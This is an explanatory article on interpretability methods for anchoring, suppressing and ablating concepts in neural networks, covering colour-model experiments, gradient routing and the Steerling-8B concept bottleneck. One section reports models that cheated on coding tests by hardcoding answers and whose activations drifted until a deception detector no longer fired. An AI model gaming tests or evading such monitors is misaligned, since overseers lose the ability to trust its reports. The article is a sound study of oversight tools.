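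Supervision was less scarce than that percentage suggests. The training colours came from a grid of only 512, with eight levels each of red, green and blue, and each colour came up about 188 times. By the formula, pure red would have received around 15 labels in a run, and its closest neighbours several each. A language model is seldom trained on the same deceptive sentence 188 times, so its labels would have to cover examples that differ much more from one another.

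Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks for each experiment from different random starting points. The encoder and decoder each had one hidden layer of 16 units in the four-dimensional version, and two hidden layers of 10 units in the five-dimensional version with repulsion. All 60 runs produced the intended arrangement in both versions, although the runs with repulsion varied more. The headline results for editing red are less representative because they come from one network per experiment, which the researchers picked for having the most selective edits among those with the best trade-offs.

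### Anchoring red in a transformer

Unlike the colour autoencoder, a transformer has a separate activation for every token at every layer, and a label such as "this paragraph contains a lie" doesn't identify the tokens that matter. In 2026 Fraser ran six experiments to test whether anchoring works under these conditions, described in *Concept control in transformers with Sparse Concept Anchoring*, a project page on Manifund. Fraser fixed each experiment's method and hypotheses in advance, and several hypotheses failed.

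The models learn a small language of equations such as "red + blue = purple", with 216 colours (six levels each of red, green and blue). They have four layers and activations of 64 numbers, again normalised to length 1. An unanchored model completed equations it had never seen almost perfectly. It also learned the geometry of colour from the equations alone. A linear probe fitted to 215 of the colours recovered the red, green and blue values of the one left out.

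The model learned the geometry, but not along any axis that someone could have named beforehand. Every colour was nearly orthogonal to every coordinate axis, as expected for arbitrary directions in 64 dimensions, where a typical cosine similarity is about 0.13. The first axis could therefore be reserved for red.

Fraser labelled whole equations, again with an 8% chance for pure red. About 0.12% of the training lines had a label. Pure red accounted for 31% of these, and the ten reddest colours for 85%.

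With the anchor term alone, red moved to its axis, but the other colours also moved towards that axis. The loss averaged over every token in a labelled equation, so in "red + blue = purple" it pulled "blue", the plus sign and the equals sign as strongly as "red". The autoencoder did not have this problem because each of its labelled examples was a single colour.

Fraser compared two remedies, separately and together. One was the anti-subspace term, which pushes all activations off red's axis. The other restricted the anchor's pull to the first colour in the equation, which determined the label at that stage. Both worked, but the restriction worked better, and combining them improved on either alone. In a later experiment, keeping the repulsion strong for longer stopped the general drift while leaving a clear margin between red and the rest.

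Restricting the pull is cheating, though, if the point is to prepare for ordinary text, where nobody knows which token contains the concept. Fraser therefore replaced it with *pooling*, which lets the loss itself favour some positions over others. If d<sub>i</sub> is the anchor loss at token i of n, the pooled loss is a soft minimum called mellowmax:

d = −(1/ω) ln[(1/n) Σ e<sup>−ωd<sub>i</sub></sup>]

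A larger ω concentrates the pull on the tokens closest to the anchor. If "red" has a loss of 0.2 and the other four tokens each have a loss of 1, a plain average gives each token 20% of the pull, while ω = 5 gives "red" 93%. Early in training, all the losses are similar, so the pull is nearly even. The loss for "red" presumably falls below the others because "red" appears in more of the labelled equations than any other token.

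With pooling, most of the alignment appeared at the red token, and other colours stayed about as far from the axis as in the unanchored model. When Fraser allowed either colour in the equation to trigger the label, the pull acted on the correct one in each equation, and separated red from the other colours as well as a version that was given the correct position. Each anchored model's accuracy at completing equations was within 0.02 of the unanchored model's. Linear probes also decoded the colours about as well from the anchored models, although that comparison was noisy.

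A final experiment tested which parts of the recipe were necessary. The method still worked with a constant anchor weight and half the training, but it needed the repulsion schedule. Replacing that schedule with a constant weight that had the same total effect lost the gradation from red to less red. This leaves less to tune than in the autoencoders, where every experiment needed its schedules.

This is still an easy setting, because each colour is a single token and its position in the colour cube is available from the embedding, before any layer has run. Fraser had earlier called a language like this a poor test of a transformer for that reason. A more worrying result from the same project suggests that one anchor may not capture a whole concept. Fraser trained an unanchored model on both colour names and hex codes (such as "#f00" for red), never mixing the two in one equation. The model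 learned both tasks but represented the same colours differently in each. Even a variant trained on mixed equations, which learned to combine the two vocabularies, kept the representations separate. An anchor trained on labels for the word "red" could easily have missed the hex version.

These experiments show that red can have a chosen place in a transformer's activations, but not that the model reads red from that place, because Fraser had not yet edited the anchored models. Fraser plans to test this by removing the anchored direction or its weights, which should reduce accuracy on equations with red to near chance without affecting the other equations. Fraser also plans to anchor an operation such as addition, and to test whether suppression can stop a model from completing an equation while leaving it able to judge whether a completed one is true. If the edits fail, the colour language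 is simple enough that it should be possible to work out why.

### Shapes, labels and numbers of anchors

Some concepts don't lie along a line, so Fraser proposes anchoring them to a subspace. This worked for the colour wheel, where the network kept its circle of hues in a plane chosen in advance. For a concept of unknown shape, Fraser suggests reserving more dimensions than it is likely to need, which is plausible but untested. Even if that works, it doesn't remove all the search that anchoring was meant to avoid. Knowing which plane contains hue is enough to erase it, but turning red into green also requires finding out how the hues are arranged within that plane.

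Labels look like the harder problem, because deception can't be calculated with a formula the way a colour's redness can. Fraser and Wielopolski propose labelling whole passages automatically or by their source, then applying a weak pull to every token in them. They expect the method's tolerance of noise to help, but concede that more complicated concepts may need a larger share of labels.

The labelling errors in the colour experiments were mild, however. Most were omissions, and most of the wrongly labelled colours were close to red. An automatic labeller for deception might make the same mistake consistently, for example by marking novels as deceptive when their characters lie. The anchor would then attract fiction along with deception, and more labels from the same labeller would only strengthen the error.

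Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research group Timaeus and once employed Fraser there, recommended the project to a funder but was wary of starting with a concept as abstract as deception. Hoogland also thought the work might stay with toy models for too long. Fraser now intends to start with sentiment, formality and refusal in small language models.

There is hardly any evidence on how many concepts a model can accommodate. The experiments anchored red, sometimes together with vivid colours. Each further concept adds attracting and repelling terms that may compete with the others and with the task. Fraser accepts that anchoring every concept would leave no room for superposition and would damage the model, but wants to anchor only a handful. Reserving one axis out of 64 takes up little capacity, and a large language model has thousands of axes. Related concepts may be a more serious difficulty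 than lack of room. Deception and manipulation probably overlap in any model that understands them, so giving them orthogonal axes would remove overlap that the task requires. Fraser wants to measure this effect with pairs of concepts that differ in how similar they naturally are.

### Could anchoring teach a model to hide its reasoning?

Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever a probe detects that it is lying. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model more honest, or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects its lies. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training against interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique", and some people have raised the same objection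 to anchoring.

Fraser replies that anchoring doesn't penalise a network for representing a concept. It only influences where the network represents it, and any suppression comes after training. This seems right for the anchor term alone, because the network reduces its loss on a labelled example by representing the concept more clearly along the chosen axis, and concealing the concept wouldn't reduce that loss.

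The reply is less convincing for the version with repulsion, which penalises every example that lies along the reserved axis, including unlabelled examples of the concept. This did no harm in the colour experiments because instances of pure red were labelled at random, so the network could not treat labelled and unlabelled reds differently. But if the labels for deception covered crude lies and consistently missed subtle ones, training would pull the crude lies onto the axis and push the subtle ones off it. Monitoring or erasing that axis would then miss the subtle lies, which matter most. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to try with colours by labelling bright reds and never dark ones.

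*The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* distinguishes direct from indirect pressure to fool a probe. In the usual reinforcement learning for language models, a probe's score affects only how strongly training reinforces an output, and no gradient passes back through the probe into the activations. Anchoring losses, however, act directly on the activations. This directness would count against Fraser's defence, so the defence has to rest on which way the pressure pushes the activations.

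Later reinforcement learning may move a concept off the axis it was anchored to, even without such pressure. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) trained models on coding tasks where they could cheat by hardcoding the test answers. Some models' activations drifted until a deception detector no longer responded to them, with or without a penalty for triggering it. Fraser's models had no second stage of training, so they provide no evidence on whether anchored concepts would drift in the same way.

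One critic in the discussion of *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* gives a different reason for caution. They want to keep interpretability tools out of training so that the tools can serve as a held-out test of alignment. Anchoring a concept removes one such test. If training has pulled labelled examples of deception onto an axis, a high reading there for similar examples shows mainly that the training worked. To find out whether the model also represents deception elsewhere, a developer would need to use probes that played no part in training, or remove the anchored concept and test whether the model can still deceive.

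## Suppressing or removing a concept

Once red is on a known axis, an engineer can remove it in two ways. *Suppression* subtracts red's component from each activation while the network runs and leaves the weights unchanged. *Weight ablation* zeroes the weights that write to and read from red's axis. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch suppression on for some users and off for others. But if it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without suppression, so removing a capability from an open-weights model requires changing the weights.

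### The two edits, step by step

Suppose an activation is z = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and red's direction is v = (1, 0, 0, 0). Suppression computes z′ = z − (z·v)v. Since z·v = 0.8, z′ = (0, 0.6, 0, 0), which has length 0.6 and so lies inside the unit sphere. The decoder was never trained on activations there.

Ablation acts before the network divides the activation by its length. Fraser and Wielopolski set to zero the encoder weights and bias that produce the first number, and the decoder weights that multiply it. Suppose the encoder's raw output for this input was (4, 3, 0, 0), which normalises to z. Ablation changes it to (0, 3, 0, 0), which normalises to (0, 1, 0, 0). This is on the sphere, so the decoder outputs the colour it normally produces for that point. Pruning, which deletes the dimension outright, gives the same outputs.

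Pure red is the extreme case. Suppression reduces (1, 0, 0, 0) to four zeros. Ablation would do the same if red lay exactly on its axis, but a trained encoder is never that precise. If the raw output is (4, 0.04, −0.03, 0), ablation leaves (0, 0.04, −0.03, 0), and normalisation scales that to (0, 0.8, −0.6, 0), so values that hardly mattered before now determine the colour.

### What happened to the colours

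Fraser and Wielopolski derive the squared error they expect for red under each edit, averaged over the red, green and blue channels.

For suppression, they assume that a decoder given only zeros relies on its biases and outputs middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Pure red is (1, 0, 0), so the error is (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²)/3 = 0.25. For ablation, they assume that red turns into a random colour (r, g, b), with each channel equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The averages of (1 − r)², g² and b² are then each 1/3, so the expected error is also 1/3.

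The table shows how much each edit raised the error in two networks, with figures from Fraser's notebooks *Experiment 2.4.1* and *Experiment 2.9.1*. The "anchored" network had only the attracting loss terms, and the "reserved" one also had the repelling terms. The table leaves out lime and purple, whose errors rose by less than 0.001 under every edit. Rotation, a third edit, turns an activation away from red without changing its length. Here, any activation within 90 degrees of red was rotated to 89 degrees from red.

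| Colour | Anchored: suppression | Anchored: rotation | Anchored: ablation | Reserved: suppression | Reserved: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.213 | 0.343 |
| Orange | 0.154 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.128 | 0.143 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Green | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Teal | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cyan | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.341 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
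| Azure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Pink | 0.158 | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.103 | 0.124 |
| Light grey | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The grey assumption is roughly right. Suppressing red raised its error by 0.284 and 0.213 in these networks, and by 0.23 in a third whose only concept term was the red anchor. Fraser and Wielopolski call 0.25 a "theoretical bound", but 0.284 exceeds it, so 0.25 is better described as an estimate. Training does not fix how the decoder responds to zeros. In an earlier network, described in *Experiment 2.2*, suppressed red came out middle grey, but red-orange came out green.

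The ablation results are even closer to their expected value, although this is weaker evidence for the random-colour assumption than it seems. In the anchored network, red's total error after ablation was 0.333333, which matches the average error for a random colour. But black, yellow and magenta each differ from red by one full channel, so turning red into any of them also gives an error of exactly 1/3. The network had almost certainly turned red into one of those three colours, and the match with the random average was a coincidence.

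Orange and pink lost about half as much accuracy as red, or a little less. Fraser considers this correct behaviour, because orange is partly red. If the concept being removed were manipulation, the equivalent of orange might be ordinary persuasion, and a developer may not want to lose half of that.

### Why suppression spared cyan

Suppression did not raise cyan's error at all, although according to the formula above it should have. Cyan lies opposite red in the anchored network, so its first number is large and negative. Subtracting (z·v)v would bring that number to zero too, and grey is as far from cyan as it is from red.

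The paper's appendix defines alignment as max(0, z·v), and the code in *Experiment 2.1* also treats negative alignments as zero and leaves those activations unchanged. In effect, the edit is z′ = z − max(0, z·v)v, which removes red but not its opposite. The appendix also sets the strength of the edit equal to the alignment, which would reduce an alignment of 0.8 to 0.16 instead of 0, but the code behind the results in the table uses full strength. In a separate experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski suppressed the whole plane of hues with a projection that removes both positive and negative components, and cyan's error rose by 0.26.

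In the anchored network, suppression acts on half of an axis and ablation on all of it, so the two are not directly comparable. Rotation helps to separate the possible causes of ablation's damage to cyan, because it also affects only the red half but keeps activations on the sphere, as ablation does. Its errors for warm colours are within about 0.004 of ablation's, and it leaves cool colours untouched. The damage to cyan therefore comes from deleting both halves of the axis, not from renormalisation.

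Zeroing a weight affects both halves of the axis from red to cyan, because the same weight carries positive and negative values. This is a problem only if the target is red alone. In the earlier *Experiment 2.6*, Fraser set out to delete "warmth", meaning the whole axis, so damage at both ends was intended.

Red can be deleted alone only if the other end of its axis is empty. Fraser's first attempt, *Experiment 2.8*, kept the four dimensions and added a term that pushed colours away from the point opposite red. Cyan survived ablation, but most greys came out much too bright, and the median error over all colours rose from 0.00001 to 0.044. Many pinks, greys and greens had ended up in red's half of the space, so they depended on the axis that Fraser deleted.

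*Experiment 2.9* added more dimensions and layers to give the network room to satisfy all the loss terms. The reserved network in the table has those changes and also the term that pushes everything off red's axis. It differs from the anchored network in size as well as in its losses, so the comparison doesn't show that the repelling terms alone spared cyan. The edit also affected light grey, whose rise of 0.0025 corresponds to a shift of about 5% of the full range in each channel.

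### How typical these networks are

Fraser and Wielopolski measure selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicts its error after the edit, using R², the share of the variation in error that similarity accounts for. For suppression, they use the square of the similarity. The edit moves an activation by z·v, so if the output moves in proportion, the squared error grows with (z·v)².

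For ablation, they use the cube of the similarity because it fits the results, and they suggest that renormalisation explains the fit. The geometry partly supports this. If θ is the angle between an activation and red, suppression moves the activation by a squared distance of cos² θ, while ablation moves it by 2 − 2 sin θ. At an alignment (cos θ) of 0.3, these are almost equal (0.090 and 0.092). At 0.8 they are 0.64 and 0.80, and at 1 they are 1 and 2. Damage should therefore rise more steeply near red under ablation than under suppression, but this calculation does not specifically predict a cube.

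The two networks in the table have R² values of 0.99 for suppression and 0.98 for ablation. Fraser and Wielopolski chose them partly for that score, and each has the highest of its 60 runs. Across all 60 runs, R² was 0.95 ± 0.02 for suppression, with a low of 0.88, and 0.86 ± 0.15 for ablation, with a low of 0.06. In the network that scored 0.06, similarity to red was almost useless for predicting which colours ablation would damage. Training 60 networks and keeping the best is practical for a colour network but not for a large language model.

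The variation between runs probably comes from the stretching of leftover numbers described above, which sends red somewhere different in each network. Fraser reports on Manifund that choosing a target in advance and redirecting the deleted concept to it removes this variation. For a language model, the obvious target might be a refusal, but the developer would then also need to know where the model represents refusal.

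### Gradient routing

Another way to prepare for removal is to control which weights learn a capability. Ordinarily, each training example produces a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction and size of that weight's update. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud and colleagues, 2024) multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the example, usually 1 to let an update through and 0 to block it. For instance, an engineer might let documents about virology update only a few chosen neurons in each layer. The mask doesn't change the model's output on an example, so blocked weights still contribute to that output but don't learn from the example.

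For example, suppose a network's output on dangerous questions is w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>, the correct answer is 1, and both weights start at 0. Ordinary training changes both weights equally and stops when each reaches 0.5, so deleting w<sub>2</sub> removes only half of the answer. If a mask blocks updates to w<sub>1</sub>, training ends with w<sub>1</sub> = 0 and w<sub>2</sub> = 1, so deleting w<sub>2</sub> removes the whole answer.

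Missing labels weaken this separation. If half of the dangerous examples have no label and the examples are mixed together, w<sub>2</sub> learns from all of them and w<sub>1</sub> only from the unlabelled half, so w<sub>1</sub> ends up near 1/3. If instead the labelled examples come first, w<sub>2</sub> reaches 1 before the unlabelled ones arrive, which leaves no error to correct, and w<sub>1</sub> stays at 0. In a real model, the unlabelled examples would also contain things the model had not learned from the labelled ones, so some of the capability would probably still leak into other weights.

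Cloud and colleagues, like Fraser and Wielopolski, localise a capability during training and then ablate it. Cloud and colleagues use gradient routing to control which weights learn from the labelled data, but this does not determine how the resulting activations are arranged. The anchoring used by Fraser and Wielopolski sets a direction for the activations, which any of the weights can help to compute.

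Fraser claims that anchoring has a further advantage because its geometry bounds side effects before the edit, whereas with gradient routing they have to be measured afterwards. This seems too strong. The geometry determines how far suppression moves an activation, but how far the output then moves depends on how steeply the decoder responds, which has to be measured. The ablation network with an R² of 0.06 had the same losses and reserved axis as the one with 0.98.

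### Other routes to the same concept

Unlike the colour networks, a transformer has no bottleneck, so a concept removed at one point may still be available to later layers. Suppose a model is completing "red + blue =", and an engineer removes the red direction from the activation at the equals sign after layer 2. The activation at the word "red" still contains that direction, because residual connections have carried it forward from the input. In layer 3, attention can copy it back to the equals sign.

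The engineer could suppress red at every token and after every layer. With ablation, the engineer would instead zero the axis in the input embeddings and in every layer that writes to the residual stream. Editing just before the output, as Steerling-8B does with its named concepts, leaves no later layers that could restore the concept. None of these edits helps if the model has a second copy of the concept along a different direction, as Fraser's unanchored transformer did with colour names and hex codes.

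Some evidence suggests that one direction can be enough. Fraser and Wielopolski cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who removed refusal from language models, with negligible loss of performance, by editing the weights so that they no longer wrote along a single direction. But refusal may be an unusually easy case, because it works rather like a switch between two kinds of response. Knowledge of virology consists of many facts, so there is less reason to expect all of it to depend on one direction.

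Measuring what an ablation has removed is also difficult because other parts of a model can compensate for it, an effect called *self-repair*. *All's Fair in Love and Love* examines self-repair in GPT-2, where some attention heads copy an earlier word into the prediction and others lower the score of words that are about to be copied. Suppose a copying head adds 5 to a name's score and a suppressing head then subtracts 3, for a total of 2. If a researcher deletes the copying head, the suppressing head no longer subtracts anything, so the total falls to 0 instead of −3. The output changes by only 2, although the deleted head contributed 5. The study found that this mechanism explains some, but not all, of the self-repair in its test task.

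Self-repair makes a small change in output poor evidence that the deleted part was unimportant. It doesn't necessarily mean that a concept has survived, since nothing restored the copied information in this example.

### Whether a removed concept can return

After suppression on a sphere, the existing decoder can't detect red, but the information is still recoverable. In the worked example, suppression left the activation at (0, 0.6, 0, 0). Every activation had length 1 beforehand, so the removed component must have had size √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, and it must have been positive because the edit is one-sided. Anyone who knows the axis can therefore rebuild the original activation exactly. A decoder trained partly on suppressed activations could presumably learn to do the same.

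After ablation, the encoder's raw output for a very red input is unusually short, because most of its length was along the deleted axis. Renormalisation removes this difference in length before the output reaches the decoder, but the raw output is still short. Pruning hides the empty dimension but not the short outputs. Fraser and Wielopolski point out that someone inspecting these lengths could discover which inputs the developer had tried to remove. They leave open whether this would help an attacker restore the concept.

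Zeroing the weights on both sides of the axis gives some protection against retraining. The gradient for a decoder weight is proportional to its input, which is now always 0. The gradient for an encoder weight is proportional to the decoder weights that its output passes through, which are also 0. So ordinary training on the reconstruction error leaves all of these weights at zero, however long it runs. If the developer had zeroed only the decoder's weights, the encoder would still output a value for red, and the decoder could soon learn to use it again.

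This protects the axis but does not guarantee that the concept stays absent. An attacker with the weights can replace the zeros with small random numbers and resume training. Even if the zeros stay in place, training could teach the network to represent red in its remaining dimensions. The reserved network has four left after ablation, and the anchored networks needed only four to rebuild every colour almost perfectly.

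RMU, a method for removing capabilities from trained language models, pushes activations for hazardous material towards random directions. It lowers scores on a test of hazardous knowledge nearly to the level of guessing, but Fraser and Wielopolski note that it remains unclear whether it removes the knowledge or only masks it. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus worries that harmful structure is often hard to remove once a model has learned it, and favours preventing it during training. Hoogland lists gradient routing and SGTM as examples of growing interest in guiding training this way.

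Fraser and Wielopolski did not retrain their ablated networks. A useful test would compare how many steps an ablated network needs to relearn red with how many a network never trained on red needs to learn it. If the ablated network learns much faster, it still contained some information about red after the ablation.

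## Routing predictions through named concepts

A developer who suppresses a concept must also consider other routes by which it could reach the output. *Concept bottleneck models* are meant to leave only one. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that the design Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 has two parts. The first predicts a list of chosen concepts from the input, such as "yellow beak" for a photograph of a bird, and the second predicts the answer from that list alone. Someone who notices that the model got the beak wrong can correct that concept and get a new answer.

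No list of named concepts contains everything a language model needs to choose the next word, though such a list may be enough for classifying birds. In 2024, a group led by Aya Ismail extended the design to generative models by adding a channel of unnamed concepts that the model learns itself. Ismail's company, Guide Labs, then used the same design for an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens of text, according to its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026).

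### The concept module

Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them one at a time, beginning with whichever it can predict most confidently, rather than writing from left to right like an ordinary language model. It is still a transformer, and each position has an activation h of 4,096 numbers. Most transformers pass the final activation straight to the output layer, but Steerling has a concept module in between, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

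Two small networks read h. One gives each of 33,732 named concepts a score between 0 and 1, and the other does the same for 101,196 unnamed ones. Each concept c also has an *embedding* K<sub>c</sub>, a learned vector of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies each embedding by its concept's score, adds up the results, and passes on

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

where k̂ is the sum over named concepts, û is the sum over unnamed concepts, and ε = h − k̂ − û is the remainder. In the finished model, only the 32 highest-scoring named concepts and the 128 highest-scoring unnamed ones enter the sums.

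The names come from an automated pipeline called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the researchers clustered the 14 million distinct tags, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus, passage by passage. To test whether people could recognise the concepts, the researchers showed annotators only the words most characteristic of each one. In 55% of responses, annotators said the words formed a recognisable concept. Annotators also rated possible names without knowing their source. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50.

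The library covers topics much better than behaviour. About 33,600 of the labels are for subject matter, 80 are for tone, and only 8 relate to alignment. A topic label can mark text *about* deception, but a developer would usually want to find text that deceives.

### What the losses reward

Steerling's main training objective is to predict the missing tokens. Madsen and colleagues add three losses to give the concept module its structure.

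The *concept loss* compares the scores with Atlas's labels. Each label applies to a whole passage, so the loss first combines the token scores into the probability that the concept appears at least once. If three tokens have scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.64. The loss treats unmarked concepts as absent, so it penalises the model for detecting a concept that the labeller missed.

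The *reconstruction loss* trains the unnamed concepts to represent whatever the labels leave out. Suppose h = (2.5, 1) and the only labelled concept has the embedding (2, 0). The unnamed concepts should then add up to (0.5, 1). But if the labeller overlooked the (2, 0) concept, the loss trains the unnamed concepts to add up to (2.5, 1), so they learn to represent the named concept as well.

The *independence loss* discourages this duplication by penalising covariance between k̂ and û, but covariance detects only linear relationships. For example, if the named part takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the unnamed part is its square, their covariance is zero even though the first determines the second. In pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses update only the network for unnamed concepts, so they affect how the module divides up h but not how the transformer computes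 it.

The concepts keep their meanings better when k̂ is sometimes calculated from the labels instead of the predicted scores. The researchers did this at every step early in pretraining and at half the steps later on. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reducing the share of steps using labels to zero had no effect on capability, but a measure of how well the embeddings matched their names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the share was held at half.

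### Calculating the effect of an edit

The output layer gives each possible token y a *logit*, a score that the model converts into a probability. The logit is the dot product of h̄ with the token's output weights W<sub>y</sub>, so it splits into the same three parts as h̄, and each named concept contributes its score times K<sub>c</sub>·W<sub>y</sub>. If K<sub>c</sub>·W<sub>y</sub> is 2, raising the concept's score from 0.1 to 0.6 adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the logit. This multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7 relative to a token whose logit stays the same. An engineer can calculate this effect before making the edit, which is impossible for an edit in the middle of a transformer.

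Editing a concept's score has no effect on the output if the module then recalculates the remainder as ε = h − k̂ − û. Suppose h = (1, 1), the concept's embedding is (2, 0), its score is 0.1, and the token's output weights are (1, 0). Then k̂ = (0.2, 0). If û = (0, 0.5), the remainder is (0.8, 0.5) and the token's logit is 1. Raising the score to 0.6 changes k̂ to (1.2, 0). If the remainder keeps its old value, the logit rises to 2, as predicted. If the module recalculates the remainder, ε becomes (−0.2, 0.5), which cancels the edit exactly and leaves the logit at 1.

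For the same reason, h̄ always equals h when nobody intervenes, so the module does not change the output. It is therefore a bottleneck only in a loose sense. Madsen and colleagues counter this with *dropout*, which randomly removes some of the remainder, ε, during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so the model has to make some of its predictions with less information from ε. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version with no remainder and proposed steering it by setting concept scores to zero or rescaling them.

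Madsen and colleagues set out three conditions under which an explanation of a model correctly describes cause and effect:

- *Nativeness*: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output. The number b in the earlier example, which recorded whether an input was red but had no effect on the output, fails this.
- *Agreement*: the explanation predicts the effect of an edit before anyone makes it. If Δℓ is the observed change in a logit and Δℓ̂ is the predicted one, then |Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ for some chosen tolerance ξ.
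- *Validity*: training has prepared the model for the edited state. For concept edits, this means keeping scores within the range that occurs in practice.

Editing a concept score while holding the remainder fixed meets the second condition with ξ = 0. Setting the score to 50 would also meet it, even though no real input can produce that score, so validity has to be a separate condition. Nativeness is less clear because the concepts are terms in the sum that produces the output, but the remainder makes up for any error in them on an unedited run.

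The exact edit is also rather limited, because it changes each token's logit by the same amount in every context. Raising a medical concept gives words such as "patient" a fixed bonus whatever the sentence is about. The edit also affects words outside the concept. Madsen and colleagues write that giving each concept its own embedding sidesteps superposition. This removes the need to search for a direction, but with nearly 135,000 embeddings in 4,096 dimensions, some must still overlap. However, an engineer can list the resulting side effects on the logits in advance.

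### Steering from earlier layers

To steer Steerling as it generates text, Guide Labs uses a different edit, made before the concept module. The researchers scale the concept's embedding to length 1 to get a direction e<sub>c</sub>, then add γe<sub>c</sub> to the activations at every layer from a chosen one onwards. They do this only at positions that are still blank. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* explains that this matches the training conditions and makes the steering fade as the text fills in.

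The same γ would affect some concepts much more than others because their directions align differently with the output weights. Madsen and colleagues therefore set it separately for each concept:

γ = τ / peak(e<sub>c</sub>), where peak(e<sub>c</sub>) = max<sub>y</sub> e<sub>c</sub>·W<sub>y</sub>

Here τ is the largest intended logit increase for any token. With τ = 5, a concept gets γ = 10 if its best-aligned token has a dot product of 0.5, and γ = 20 if that dot product is 0.25.

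The rise would be exactly τ if the vector were added once, just before the output layer. In practice it is added at several layers, and later attention and nonlinear steps can amplify it, weaken it or turn it into something else. The output layer uses the embedding as the concept's direction, but an earlier layer may represent the same concept along a different direction. Pretraining also never included such injections, so the edit failed the validity condition until later training taught the model to respond to it.

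Generation makes prediction harder still. Each token the model fills in becomes part of the input for the next step, so one changed word can alter everything that follows. The exact sum can predict how a score edit affects one set of logits, but with Steerling, as with any other steered model, finding out what injection does to a paragraph requires generating the paragraph and reading it.

To suppress a concept, Madsen and colleagues use a negative γ and also lower the logits of tokens associated with the concept. Simple subtraction would change the logit of token v from ℓ<sub>v</sub> to ℓ<sub>v</sub> − s(W<sub>v</sub>·e<sub>c</sub>), where s is the strength. With s = 3, a token with a dot product of 2 loses 6, but one with a dot product of −1 *gains* 3. When they tried this on a concept for academic and commercial publishing, it promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints".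 They fixed this with a gate:

ℓ<sub>v</sub> → ℓ<sub>v</sub> − s · ReLU(W<sub>v</sub>·e<sub>c</sub>)

The second token's logit then no longer changes, much as the one-sided suppression of red left cyan alone.

The gated subtraction doesn't depend on whether the concept is active, so it acts on words more than on meanings. Madsen and colleagues give "Penguin" as an example of a token that fits a publishing concept. If the token aligns with that concept in Steerling, suppressing the concept would also make "Penguin" less likely in a passage about Antarctica.

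### Measuring the structure

Madsen and colleagues track four measures of how well the concept module works. The table gives each measure after pretraining, after *mid-training* on another 150 billion tokens, and after instruction tuning, which trains the model to answer requests.

| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
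| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (maximum 1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between embeddings and names (maximum 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low concept loss is weak evidence that the model predicts concepts well, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts and almost all of them are absent from any given passage. In the researchers' evaluation of Atlas's labeller, it assigned about eight concepts to each passage. If the passages in this test had similar numbers of labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

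*Concept contribution* is the share of a logit that comes from the concept module rather than the remainder, ignoring signs. It includes unnamed concepts, so a high value doesn't mean that named concepts account for most of the logit. Ignoring signs can also make the remainder look less important than it is. If named concepts add 6 to a logit, unnamed ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the concept contribution is 11/12, or 92%. The logit is 2, so the remainder supplies half of it.

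The match between embeddings and concept names is more informative, because pretraining doesn't directly reward it. A language model rates how well each embedding's most-promoted tokens fit the concept's name. The average rating is slightly below 4, where a 4 means that most of the tokens fit, with minor noise.

All four measures improved with compute in a series of smaller models, both diffusion and ordinary left-to-right. Increasing model size mainly improved the concept and independence losses, while adding training text mainly improved the match with names. No single split of compute between the two was best for all four measures. Ismail and colleagues had found a less favourable pattern in 2025, using three model sizes and partly different measures. Independence improved as models grew, but concept detection and the focus of each concept on particular tokens stayed about the same.

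The concept models in the 2026 series used between 10<sup>19</sup> and about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> arithmetic operations, and Steerling used about 250 times the upper figure. Extrapolating to Steerling's scale from compute alone gave a concept contribution of 0.915 and a match of 3.87, both close to the actual values after mid-training. The actual independence loss was 1.55, which is better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second fit that treated model size and training data separately.

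Steerling's training also shows that more compute doesn't guarantee cleaner separation. The independence loss stayed low for the first two-thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply. The researchers attribute the rise to a schedule that by then masked most of the text and relied more on predicted concepts. Mid-training brought the loss down, but instruction tuning raised it to its highest value in the table. They suggest that concepts may appear differently in conversations than in ordinary text, but don't know the cause.

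### The cost in capability

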